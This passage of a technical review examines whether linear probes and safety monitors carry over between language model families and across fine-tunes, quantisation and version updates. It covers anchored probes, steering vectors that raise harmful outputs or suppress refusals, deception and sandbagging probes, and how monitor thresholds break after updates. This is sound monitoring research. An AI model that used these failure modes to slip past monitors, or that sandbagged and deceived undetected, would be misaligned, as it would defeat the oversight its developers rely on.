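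The reported evidence for this is weak because it includes neither a test on heads left out of the fit nor a control with shuffled heads. Each model has 1,024 heads, and each probe has 128 weights. Even if every probe in both models pointed in a random direction, the best rotation would give Vicuna's probes an average cosine of about 0.30 with their counterparts in Mistral. Each rotated probe would then contain a little of Mistral's own probe, so it would tend to do better on the heads where Mistral's probe does well. Overfitting alone should therefore raise the correlation somewhat.

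There is also some doubt about what the scores describe. According to the appendix, the researchers read the activations after the attention output matrix, which has already mixed the heads together. In that case, each "head" is a block of 128 coordinates. These blocks would stay the same within a family, because a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates, but there is no reason for them to correspond between families.

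### Steering vectors

Researchers often compute a steering vector as the average difference between a model's activations for two contrasting sets of texts, such as happy and unhappy ones. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, moved such vectors between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted general linear maps by least squares and tested 11 concepts, including harmfulness, refusal and fear. This table gives the share of answers to 50 harmful prompts that a classifier judged harmful:

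| Source → target | No steering | Target's own vector | Map fitted on texts about harm | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36% |
| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 98% | 64% |

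The maps fitted on texts about harm did well on a test they could hardly fail. The researchers had only 128 to 1,000 examples per concept, and the models have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. With so few examples, the map can generally reproduce the target model's vectors for those texts exactly. It then turns the average difference in the source model into the average difference in the target, which is the target's own steering vector. This would happen even if the two models had nothing in common. (For harm, the researchers used the main direction of the differences instead of their average, but much the same argument applies.) Results for the concepts where they used the average fit this explanation. In Llama 2, the probability of choosing the answer that accepts correction was 91.2% with the model's own vector and 91.4% with either transferred one.

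The maps fitted on another concept are the proper test of shared structure, and they provide evidence for it. Harmful answers increased in all six transfer directions, although the effect was much weaker in five. Some transfers failed altogether: the fear vector had no useful effect on Llama 2 from either source model. For harm, fear and two other concepts, the researchers also chose the steering strength by hand for each model pair.

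Two further baselines used no map or a random one. In tests with two answer options, both usually left the target model choosing the intended answer about half the time, so transfer does need a suitable map. For these tests, the researchers used layer 13 of 32 in the Llama models and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2, at relative depths of 0.41 and 0.64. Because these depths differ, a successful transfer, like a successful stitch, is poor evidence that the models' stages match.

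*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an affine map connects any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. The researchers fitted maps from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of general text, which avoided the problem of too few examples. Judging by 15 responses at each steering strength, the smaller model's vector for suppressing refusals, once mapped, had about the same effect on the larger model as the larger model's own vector.

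They also compared the two vectors on 13 sets of two-choice questions. The larger model's preferences under one vector correlated with its preferences under the other at 0.73–0.98. But these are the same model's answers to the same questions, so they would correlate strongly even if neither vector did anything. A random vector would be a useful control. Such maps don't always work, since Chen and colleagues failed to transfer the vector for Greek between the same two sizes of Gemma.

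Bello and colleagues also describe a parallel study by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who mainly used a nonlinear map and fitted it on the same data as the steering vectors. With affine maps, Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results. None of these three studies shows whether a rotation would have been enough.

### Differences that no linear map removes

Some differences between models remain after either a rotation or an affine map. *Double Trouble* (2026) examined how learning a second language during pretraining affects a model's representation of a language it shares with other models. On concepts left out of the fit, the measured difference was 0.386 after a rotation and 0.580 after an affine map, so the more flexible map gave a worse match. The difference was present at the first saved checkpoint (step 500) and at every later one up to step 3,000.

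A rotation accounts for nearly all of the difference between copies of one small model. Between models trained on different text, it captures the main directions well enough to identify a sentence or transfer a simple fact, but it leaves large errors in the many directions where vectors vary less. The middle layers of different architectures match better after a general linear map, and such a map can transfer steering vectors between families. Both kinds of map are most likely to fail on rare or specific meanings, as with mathematical notation and the steering vector for Greek, and a monitor often has to detect such meanings. The rotation tests on language models all used models with at most about 7 billion parameters.

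## Can a monitor trained on one model read a model from another family?

A monitor trained on one model can sometimes read a model from another family, depending on what it monitors. A probe that uses raw activations is useless on another family, but a probe that uses each text's distances to a fixed set of example texts often keeps most of its accuracy. Such probes transfer almost perfectly when they predict which answer a model is about to choose, and less well when they detect unsafe replies. In one test on mathematics, transfer failed completely. Some of the successes may come from the text that both models read rather than from a shared way of representing their own behaviour.

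### Reusing the old probe, with or without a map

The simplest option is to run the old probe on the new model unchanged, which requires both models to have the same width. Bakker and Louizos tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They trained probes for multiple-choice quizzes on each model and ran them on the other. AUROC averaged 0.48 over 24 tests, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with about 0.97 for probes used on their own model. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70 because an arbitrary direction in the new model can correlate positively or negatively with the right answer by accident.

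A developer could instead use a linear map to carry the new model's activations into the old model's space. Gorbett and Jana's classifiers still worked well on mapped last-layer activations when the map had been trained on texts like those in the task. A small independent experiment on models with 1–3 billion parameters had less success. It first compared Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models on 10,000 general texts at nine depths. Debiased CKA between families peaked at about 0.2 and averaged 0.05–0.11, which was clearly above chance but well below the average of 0.61 between two sizes of Llama 3.2.

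The experiment then moved probes between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a linear map fitted on the general texts. A probe for news stories about sport was right 71% of the time, compared with 97% between the two Llama models. A probe for toxic text was right 64% of the time, compared with 74% between the Llama models. A probe for positive film reviews did no better than chance when moved between Gemma and Qwen.

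This is weak evidence against linear maps. It covers only one pair of small models from different families, and it measures accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall even when the ranking of texts stays the same. A map fitted on the news stories themselves also scored 50%, worse than the general map, so the fitting may have gone wrong.

### A shared network with an adapter for each model

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, built a larger detector called ACT-ViT, which several models can share. It predicts whether a model's answer is wrong, using activations from all layers and many tokens:

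1. Save the activations at every layer and token of the answer.
2. Shrink this block to 8 layers by 100 tokens, whatever the model's depth, by keeping the largest values among neighbouring layers.
3. Multiply each vector by a matrix that belongs to the model, called its adapter, so that all models end up with vectors of the same width.
4. Pass the result to a shared network, a transformer of the kind used for images.

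The researchers used Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets. They trained the detector on two of the models, froze the shared network and trained only a new adapter for the third. The detector beat the best ordinary probe in 13 of 15 cases. For Qwen on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the detector's AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.806 for the probe.

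But the new adapter learns from labelled answers by the new model, so the developer still has to collect labels. Training on other models also seems to help little. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on a single model and dataset, and the version with the frozen network beat it by only 0.003 on average over the 15 cases. Most of the advantage over ordinary probes therefore comes from reading many layers and tokens at once.

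The method can reduce the number of labels needed in an easier case, where the detector has already been trained on the target model's activations from other datasets. For Mistral on HotpotQA, 1,000 labelled examples were then enough to beat an ordinary probe trained on 10,000.

Their layer-by-layer results also show why moving a single-layer probe between models is risky. On questions about film casts, the signal was strongest around the middle of Llama and Mistral but in the last layers of Qwen. Using the best position for Mistral lowered AUROC by about 0.07 on either of the other models.

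### Distances to anchor texts

Bakker and Louizos wanted a method that needs neither labels from the new model nor a fitted map. They built on relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023 to connect separately trained networks. A relative representation describes a text by its distances from a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. The distance to a given anchor means the same thing in both models, unlike the value of a single coordinate.

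1. Choose k anchors from the probe's training data. Bakker and Louizos used 300 for quizzes and mathematics and 600 for safety.
2. Run both models on the anchors and save the activations. This step needs no labels.
3. For each text x, join the activations from all layers end to end into one long vector g(x). In Llama 3.1 8B it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
4. Compute the angle between this vector and that of each anchor aᵢ:

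   rᵢ(x) = arccos [g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(aᵢ)‖)].

5. Train a linear probe on the k angles in the old model, which gives a score s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ + b.
6. In the new model, compute the angles from its own activations and use the same weights.

Here is an example with three anchors. The old model has two coordinates and the new one has three.

| Text | Vector in old model | Vector in new model |
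|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1: a soup recipe | (1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Anchor 2: cleaning an oven | (1, 1) | (2, 0, −2) |
| Anchor 3: building a bomb | (0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| New text: baking bread | (4, 1) | (1, 1, −4) |
| New text: making a detonator | (−1, 3) | (6, 1, 1) |

The angles between the new texts and the anchors, in degrees, are:

| Text and model | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Anchor 1 minus anchor 3 |
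|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread, old model | 14 | 31 | 76 | −62 |
| Bread, new model | 19 | 34 | 76 | −57 |
| Detonator, old model | 108 | 63 | 18 | 90 |
| Detonator, new model | 99 | 55 | 13 | 86 |

Suppose the probe subtracts the third angle from the first and raises an alarm if the result is above zero. It makes the same decision in both models, although none of the vectors match.

Over a small range of angles, the arccosine is close to a straight line, so the probe's score is roughly a constant minus a weighted sum of inner products with the anchors. That sum equals a single inner product with a weighted sum of the anchors' vectors. An anchored probe is therefore close to an ordinary linear probe on vectors rescaled to equal length, and its direction is a weighted combination of the anchors' vectors, such as three times anchor 12 minus two times anchor 40. Moving the probe to another model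 means keeping the weights and using that model's vectors for the same anchors.

Rotating a model's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the angles between them unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes those angles. The method therefore requires the angles to be roughly the same in both models, at least where the probe is sensitive to them.

Joining all the layers removes the need to find matching ones, but a successful transfer then gives little evidence about shared stages. The inner product of two joined vectors is the sum of the inner products at each layer, and Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers first, so the layers with the longest vectors count most. A variant that used a single layer at the same relative depth in both models did about as well. When the researchers chose that depth using only the old models, the variant reached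 0.785 on mathematics, compared with 0.780 for the joined version.

### How much performance survives

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of monitor:

- Quizzes: just before the model answers a multiple-choice question, the probe predicts either the option the model will choose or the option that is right.
- Safety: the probe predicts whether Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify harmful content, would call the monitored model's reply unsafe.
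- Mathematics: after 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

The quiz and safety experiments used six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and Qwen3 4B. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model was treated in turn as the new one. When several old models were available, the researchers chose the one whose probe worked best on the other old models. They call this choice calibration, but it is unrelated to calibrating similarity scores by shuffling.

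| Task and dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Moved from an average model | Moved from the selected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Right option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Right option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
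| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

The quiz rows are for questions with two options. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, so the fair measure of what survives is the share of the AUROC above 0.5. For mathematics it is

(0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5) = 0.280 / 0.318, or 88%.

By this measure, the selected probes kept 99% of their performance for the option the model chose, 91% for the correct option, 85% for safety and 88% for mathematics. The transferred mathematics probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model.

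These figures are averages over datasets, and the results on some datasets were much worse. The same calculation gives 81% for BeaverTails and only 59% for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Model family made little difference. On the safety tasks, pairs from the same family averaged 0.849 and pairs from different families averaged 0.808. The direction of transfer could matter far more. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral scored 0.829, and one moved the other way scored 0.429. If the angles between text representations were the same in both models, both probes would have transferred without loss. Bakker and Louizos also found that neither CKA nor the agreement between two models' anchor distances reliably predicted how well a probe transferred.

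### Weak models and TruthfulQA

The TruthfulQA average is low mainly because of Llama 3.2 3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe trained on its own activations worked well. Llama 3.2 3B was the least accurate model on these questions, with 55.8% right. Across all 36 combinations of model and quiz, the new model's accuracy and how well probes transferred to it had a rank correlation of 0.976.

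One would expect this if the transferred probes mostly detect the option the model is about to choose. With two options, a probe that perfectly detected only the model's choice would have an AUROC for the right option about equal to the model's accuracy. Such a probe would average about 0.96 on SciQ, where the six models averaged 96% accuracy, but would score only about 0.56, close to chance, on a model that is right 56% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B's own probe must also use other information, such as knowledge the model has but doesn't use in its answer, or cues in how true and false options are worded.

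The same explanation fits much of a test on three sizes of Llama, using a broader selection of MMLU questions:

| Probe trained on | Used on 1B | Used on 8B | Used on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe trained on the smallest model (1B) works almost as well on the largest (70B) as the largest model's own probe. Bakker and Louizos conclude that developers could train a probe on labelled data from a small model and use it on a large one. But the 1B probe does far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model, which would happen if it detects the answer a model is about to give and the larger model is right more often. This kind of transfer is useful for a quiz, where the right option is the same for every model. It is weaker evidence that a probe for misbehaviour would transfer,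 since a small model may not misbehave in the same way as a large one.

In the table, the probe from the 70B model does worse on the 8B model than the probe from the 1B model does. Detecting the coming answer can't explain this result. Bakker and Louizos suggest that large models' probes rely on finer distinctions that smaller models lack or encode differently.

### New families

Bakker and Louizos then froze their probes and tried them on three models that had played no part in choosing them. OLMo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B all did well on quizzes, with averages of 0.90–0.94 for the right option. Safety was much less reliable:

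| New model | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe | BeaverTails, transferred | BeaverTails, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.951 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.726 | 0.869 | 0.630 | 0.856 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.669 | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.852 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain. The test set has 200 prompts, and only 1.0–4.8% of the models' replies were unsafe, so some scores depend on two or three examples. Toxic-chat is a better test because 9–12% of replies were unsafe.

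The clearest failure was on mathematics. Probes trained on the other models scored 0.524 on GPT OSS 20B, close to chance, while a probe trained on its own activations scored 0.787. Its activations therefore contained the information in a linearly readable form, but the other models' probes could not detect it. This may be partly because GPT OSS is a mixture-of-experts model and the other four are not. It also reasons before writing out a solution, so its first 128 tokens are probably a different kind of text from the probes' training data. Testing the probes at the start of its written solution would help separate these explanations.

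Safety probes performed worse when the data changed along with the model. Probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on a different model's Toxic-chat replies, compared with 0.796 in the reverse direction. Toxic-chat's real chatbot conversations lay further from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails texts did from the Toxic-chat anchors. Mixing anchors from both datasets did not reliably help.

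### Losses at a 10% false-positive rate

The losses are larger when measured at a particular threshold, which an operator has to choose. This table shows the share of positive examples each probe caught when it raised false alarms on 10% of negative examples. For mathematics, the positives are correct solutions.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Moved from the selected model |
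|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86% | 82% | 64% |
| Toxic-chat | 69% | 66% | 53% |
| MATH | 41% | 49% | 39% |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, the selected probes caught only 34% on TruthfulQA, while guessing would catch 10%. That false-positive rate is a hundred times the 0.1% that Anthropic used when it tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. Even these figures assume that someone has set the threshold correctly for the new model, which requires examples from that model.

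More complex probes transferred less easily. A small nonlinear network averaged 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat when applied to another model, barely better than guessing. Rescaling its inputs with the new model's anchors raised these averages to 0.765 and 0.780. Letting the probe learn which tokens to attend to worked less well than averaging over the reply, even within one model. A developer whose current monitor is nonlinear may therefore need a simpler one to transfer between models.

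### Does the probe detect the model's state or the meaning of the text?

Both models in a transfer test process the same kind of text, and any capable model represents what a text is about. A monitor that detects questions about explosives could transfer between models for that reason alone. That is fine if the monitor only has to classify requests, but it would not show that the monitor can predict what a particular model will do.

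The safety results are especially open to this objection because Llama Guard assigns the labels from the prompt and the reply, so the text contains everything needed to predict them. Whether a solution will be correct depends on the model, but many models fail on hard problems, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising those problems. Predicting the model's choice of option looks like better evidence of a shared internal state, but the model is about to output that letter, and its output probabilities reveal the choice without a probe.

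Bakker and Louizos tested whether models arrange the anchors alike. They hid the anchors' identities and tried to match 600 of them between two models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Between families, they matched 10.3% on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat. So the models share a good deal of structure, but similar texts lying close together in both models would produce the same result.

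A text-only baseline would help settle this. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. One could train a classifier on these weighted counts with the old model's labels, then run it on the new model's texts. If it did as well as the transferred probe, the shared text would be enough to explain the transfer. Bakker and Louizos compare their transferred probes with other probes, not with a text classifier.

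Studies within a single model suggest that the choice of baseline matters. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision whether to intervene beat a TF-IDF text classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned, and by much more afterwards. But the classifier saw only the prompt, so part of the later gain may come from the reasoning the model had written by then. A probe in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts when a model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to a misleading shortcut. It beat TF-IDF by 0.11 AUROC, but a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's predictions came within 0.033 of the probe, too small a gap to show that the probe was better.

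The second baseline, entropy, matters for transfer because it means the same thing in every model and needs no anchors or maps. However, it isn't always a good substitute for a probe. On Bar-Shalom and colleagues' datasets, simple scores based on output probabilities reached only 0.56–0.75 at best, well below most of the probes.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examines the comparison with text more formally. A model computes its activations A from its input O, so A = f(O) for some fixed function f. For any outcome Y, it follows that

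I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that someone who already knows the whole input learns nothing more about Y from the activations. An observer with enough computing power could run the model and obtain them. In practice the question is whether a cheap probe finds something that an affordable text classifier misses.

Gao compared monitors that use visible text, activations or both, and set each threshold on separate data to keep false alarms within 5%:

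| What the monitor predicts | AUROC: text / activations / both | Share caught: text / activations / both |
|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.940 / 0.945 / 0.957 | 38% / 50% / 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B will refuse | 0.899 / 0.934 / 0.935 | 61% / 72% / 72% |
| A Qwen agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.786 / 0.803 / 0.799 | 5% / 5% / 3% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.850 / 0.874 / 0.871 | Too little data to set a threshold |

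The evidence that activations help is most convincing for refusals. Adding them raised the share of refusals caught by 11 percentage points, even though the text monitor already included forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For high-stakes requests, the text monitor used only words, so a stronger one might do as well without activations. In the two agent tests, adding activations to text did not reliably improve results. The test of planted instructions had 38 positive cases, slightly fewer than Gao had planned.

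Each of these monitors was tested only on the model it was trained on. For refusals, monitors that used activations scored 0.035 higher in AUROC than those that used text. Moving an anchored probe to another model lowered its score by 0.038–0.085 on safety and mathematics. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but the loss from transfer could easily erase the whole advantage over text.

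A stricter test would use only prompts on which two models behave differently, such as mathematics problems that one solves and the other gets wrong. A classifier that reads only the problem would give both models the same score, so a transferred probe that predicted which model would succeed must be detecting something about the model or about the solution it has begun to write.

### Deception

One result on detecting deception across families is encouraging. *Rift* (2026) also describes activations in relative terms, rescales them for each model and trains a linear probe to separate honest from deceptive answers. In six transfers between families, without labels from the new model, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933.

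The main concern is that the models lied because a role-play prompt told them to, and the lies shared one template, so the probe may have learned the phrasing. *Rift* reports that the probe also works on lies elicited in other formats. But a control for answer length gave mixed results across families, and a text classifier might also do well on such data. A model that lies on instruction may also differ internally from one that misleads its developer without being told to.

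Deception probes often fail on new datasets even when the model stays the same. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other deception datasets. The directions a probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training data, while more abstract directions transferred to the other datasets. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model pick out the abstract directions and trained the probe on those alone. This closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result for reports about insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

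In a separate test on five Llama and Gemma models with 1–9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-played lies failed more severely. They scored only 0.16–0.27 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked the deceptive answers as more honest than the honest ones. Mapping such a probe perfectly to another family would preserve this error.

None of the cross-family experiments covers sabotage, unprompted deception or sandbagging. Bakker and Louizos also leave long documents and multi-turn conversations to future work, although agents produce both. The largest model in their cross-family tests has 20 billion parameters, and it is the one on which the mathematics probe failed.

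## Does a monitor survive when its model is updated or replaced?

Most replacement models come from the same family as the old one. A developer compresses, fine-tunes or further trains the old model, and the new one, derived from the old weights, keeps roughly the same coordinates, so the old probe can run on it unchanged. In tests up to November 2026, these frozen probes usually still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, although some fine-tunes damaged certain probes badly. Their thresholds were less reliable. In the worst case, a monitor's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% while its AUROC hardly changed.

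### Four kinds of successor

Successors differ in how much they keep of the old model's weights:

| Successor | Relation to the old weights | Can the old probe run? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | The same weights, stored less precisely | Yes |
| Fine-tune | The old weights after some further training | Yes |
| New version | Often the old weights after much more training | Yes, if the width is the same |
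| Newly trained model | None, since training starts from new random numbers | Only if the width is the same, and its scores mean nothing |

Duan tested compressed copies and small fine-tunes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested heavier fine-tunes, including reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested new versions and post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant. None of these studies set out to test a model trained from scratch. That case resembles a change of family, where an unchanged probe did no better than guessing.

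You can't tell from a version number which kind of successor a model is. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from the chat version of Qwen2-7B to that of Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.975. The AUROC would have been close to 0.5 between unrelated models, so the newer model almost certainly inherited the older one's coordinates. They could not include Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 because the two models differ in width.

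### Compressed copies and small fine-tunes

Duan trained four kinds of probe as monitors on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse. Each probe reads the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan then froze the probes and updated the models with five kinds of quantisation (storing a model's numbers in fewer bits) and seven kinds of fine-tuning.

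All the fine-tunes used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In merged LoRA, the developer adds this to the original weights after training. QLoRA trains the addition on top of a quantised model. Five training runs for each probe brought the total to 2,520 combinations, or cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
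|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning appears in both models. Quantisation is designed to preserve a model's outputs, which seems to leave its activations nearly unchanged too, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs.

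The fine-tuning percentages rest on less evidence than 1,680 cells might suggest, because they cover only four distinct fine-tunes of each model: one on general instructions, one on removing personal information and two on safety. The merged models are the same fine-tunes as the unmerged ones, and almost exactly the same cells failed in both.

The type of monitor mattered as much as the type of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These figures include quantised models, so they understate the damage from fine-tuning. Quantisation caused only 16 drops this large across all four monitors, so at least 344 of the personal-information monitor's 360 came from its 420 fine-tuned cells, a failure rate of 82% or more.

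The probe for personal information may be especially fragile because it has to detect a small detail, such as a phone number, in text that is otherwise the same. One of the fine-tunes also trained the models to rewrite this kind of text. The refusal monitor's labels only separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming, so its apparent robustness doesn't show that a probe for what the model actually does would survive. In a smaller check with 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

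A monitor needs to be rechecked even when its model has only been compressed. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous conference submission, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* (2026), in which a monitor flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold after a type of pruning that sets two of every four weights to zero. The paper also found that a probe can keep its AUROC when the compressed model no longer refuses harmful requests. The probe's ability to recognise a dangerous request therefore doesn't show how the model will answer it.

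### The signal moved

When a probe's AUROC falls, the information it relied on may have disappeared from the activations or moved to a different direction. Suppose harmful prompts start at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), and the probe reads the first number. If fine-tuning moves the two groups to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe gives every prompt the same score, but a new probe that reads the second number separates them perfectly. If fine-tuning moves both groups to (0, 0), no probe can separate them.

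Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe with the median recovery would reach about 0.948. In most cases, a linear probe could still detect the distinction after the update.

A repair that keeps the old probe is stronger evidence that the same signal moved than one that trains a new probe, because a new probe might rely on a different clue. Duan's realignment method needs no labels. It fits a map from the new model's activations to the old model's on the same prompts, then runs the old probe on the mapped activations.

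Duan tried this on 216 cells. The frozen probe was still good enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if the probe regained half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but the typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and probes for harmful requests returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

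Leask and Al Moubayed reached a similar conclusion by rewriting a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, without losing accuracy on the task. Their method resembles the anchored probes that worked across families, but uses far fewer example texts. They report that affine maps don't affect the rewritten probes. Using these probes, they found that some failures when moving a probe between a base model and its fine-tune come partly from simple transformations of the activations, and that fine-tuning changes the underlying structure less than other methods suggest.

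### A 35-degree turn that did little harm

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 450 prompts from XSTest, where harmless and dangerous requests share the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model, DeepSeek's reasoning model and the original developer's chat model. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from another dataset, OR-Bench.

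Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Such a turn costs less than one might expect. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the two averages are d spreads apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In the simplest case, a turn by an angle θ leaves the old probe with a separation of d × cos θ. If a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.93, d is about 2.09. After a turn of 30 degrees the old probe keeps 87% of that, or 1.81, and its AUROC is still 0.90.

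On the reasoning models, the frozen probes lost even less than the angles alone predicted, keeping 88–98% of the separation rather than 82–86%. Part of the turn was probably at right angles to the probe's weights and so did not affect the score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts, and the size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. A developer therefore learns little from measuring this angle and should test the probe itself.

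These results are much better than Duan's, and so are Shire and Kim's. In nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, Shire and Kim found a median loss of 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. They could not identify the cause of the gap because the models, data and amount of training all differed. The choice of layer may explain some of it. Duan's figures cover six fixed layers, while the other two studies used the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw losses of up to 0.106, and up to 0.157 with a weaker penalty on large probe weights.

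### A stable ranking with a broken threshold

A monitor's threshold must also still work after an update, and Shire and Kim tested this directly. They trained each probe on 4,000 labelled prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They then ran the probe on the updated model with the same threshold and prompts. Their main results cover 18 tests of 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters, with two of the updates tested on two datasets.

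The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its original value in seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. None of the 18 monitors had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base → chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
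| Gemma 2 9B, base → chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2.5-7B, both chat | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

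The ranking can survive this. For example, suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average, harmful ones score 2, and both groups have a spread of 1. The update adds 1.3 to every score.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | 0 | 1.3 |
| Average harmful score | 2 | 3.3 |
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 15% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 37% | 83% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

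Because the scores all shift equally, their ranking and the AUROC don't change. But the threshold is now only 1.03 spreads above the average harmless prompt's score, down from 2.33. This simplified calculation comes close to what happened with Mistral 7B.

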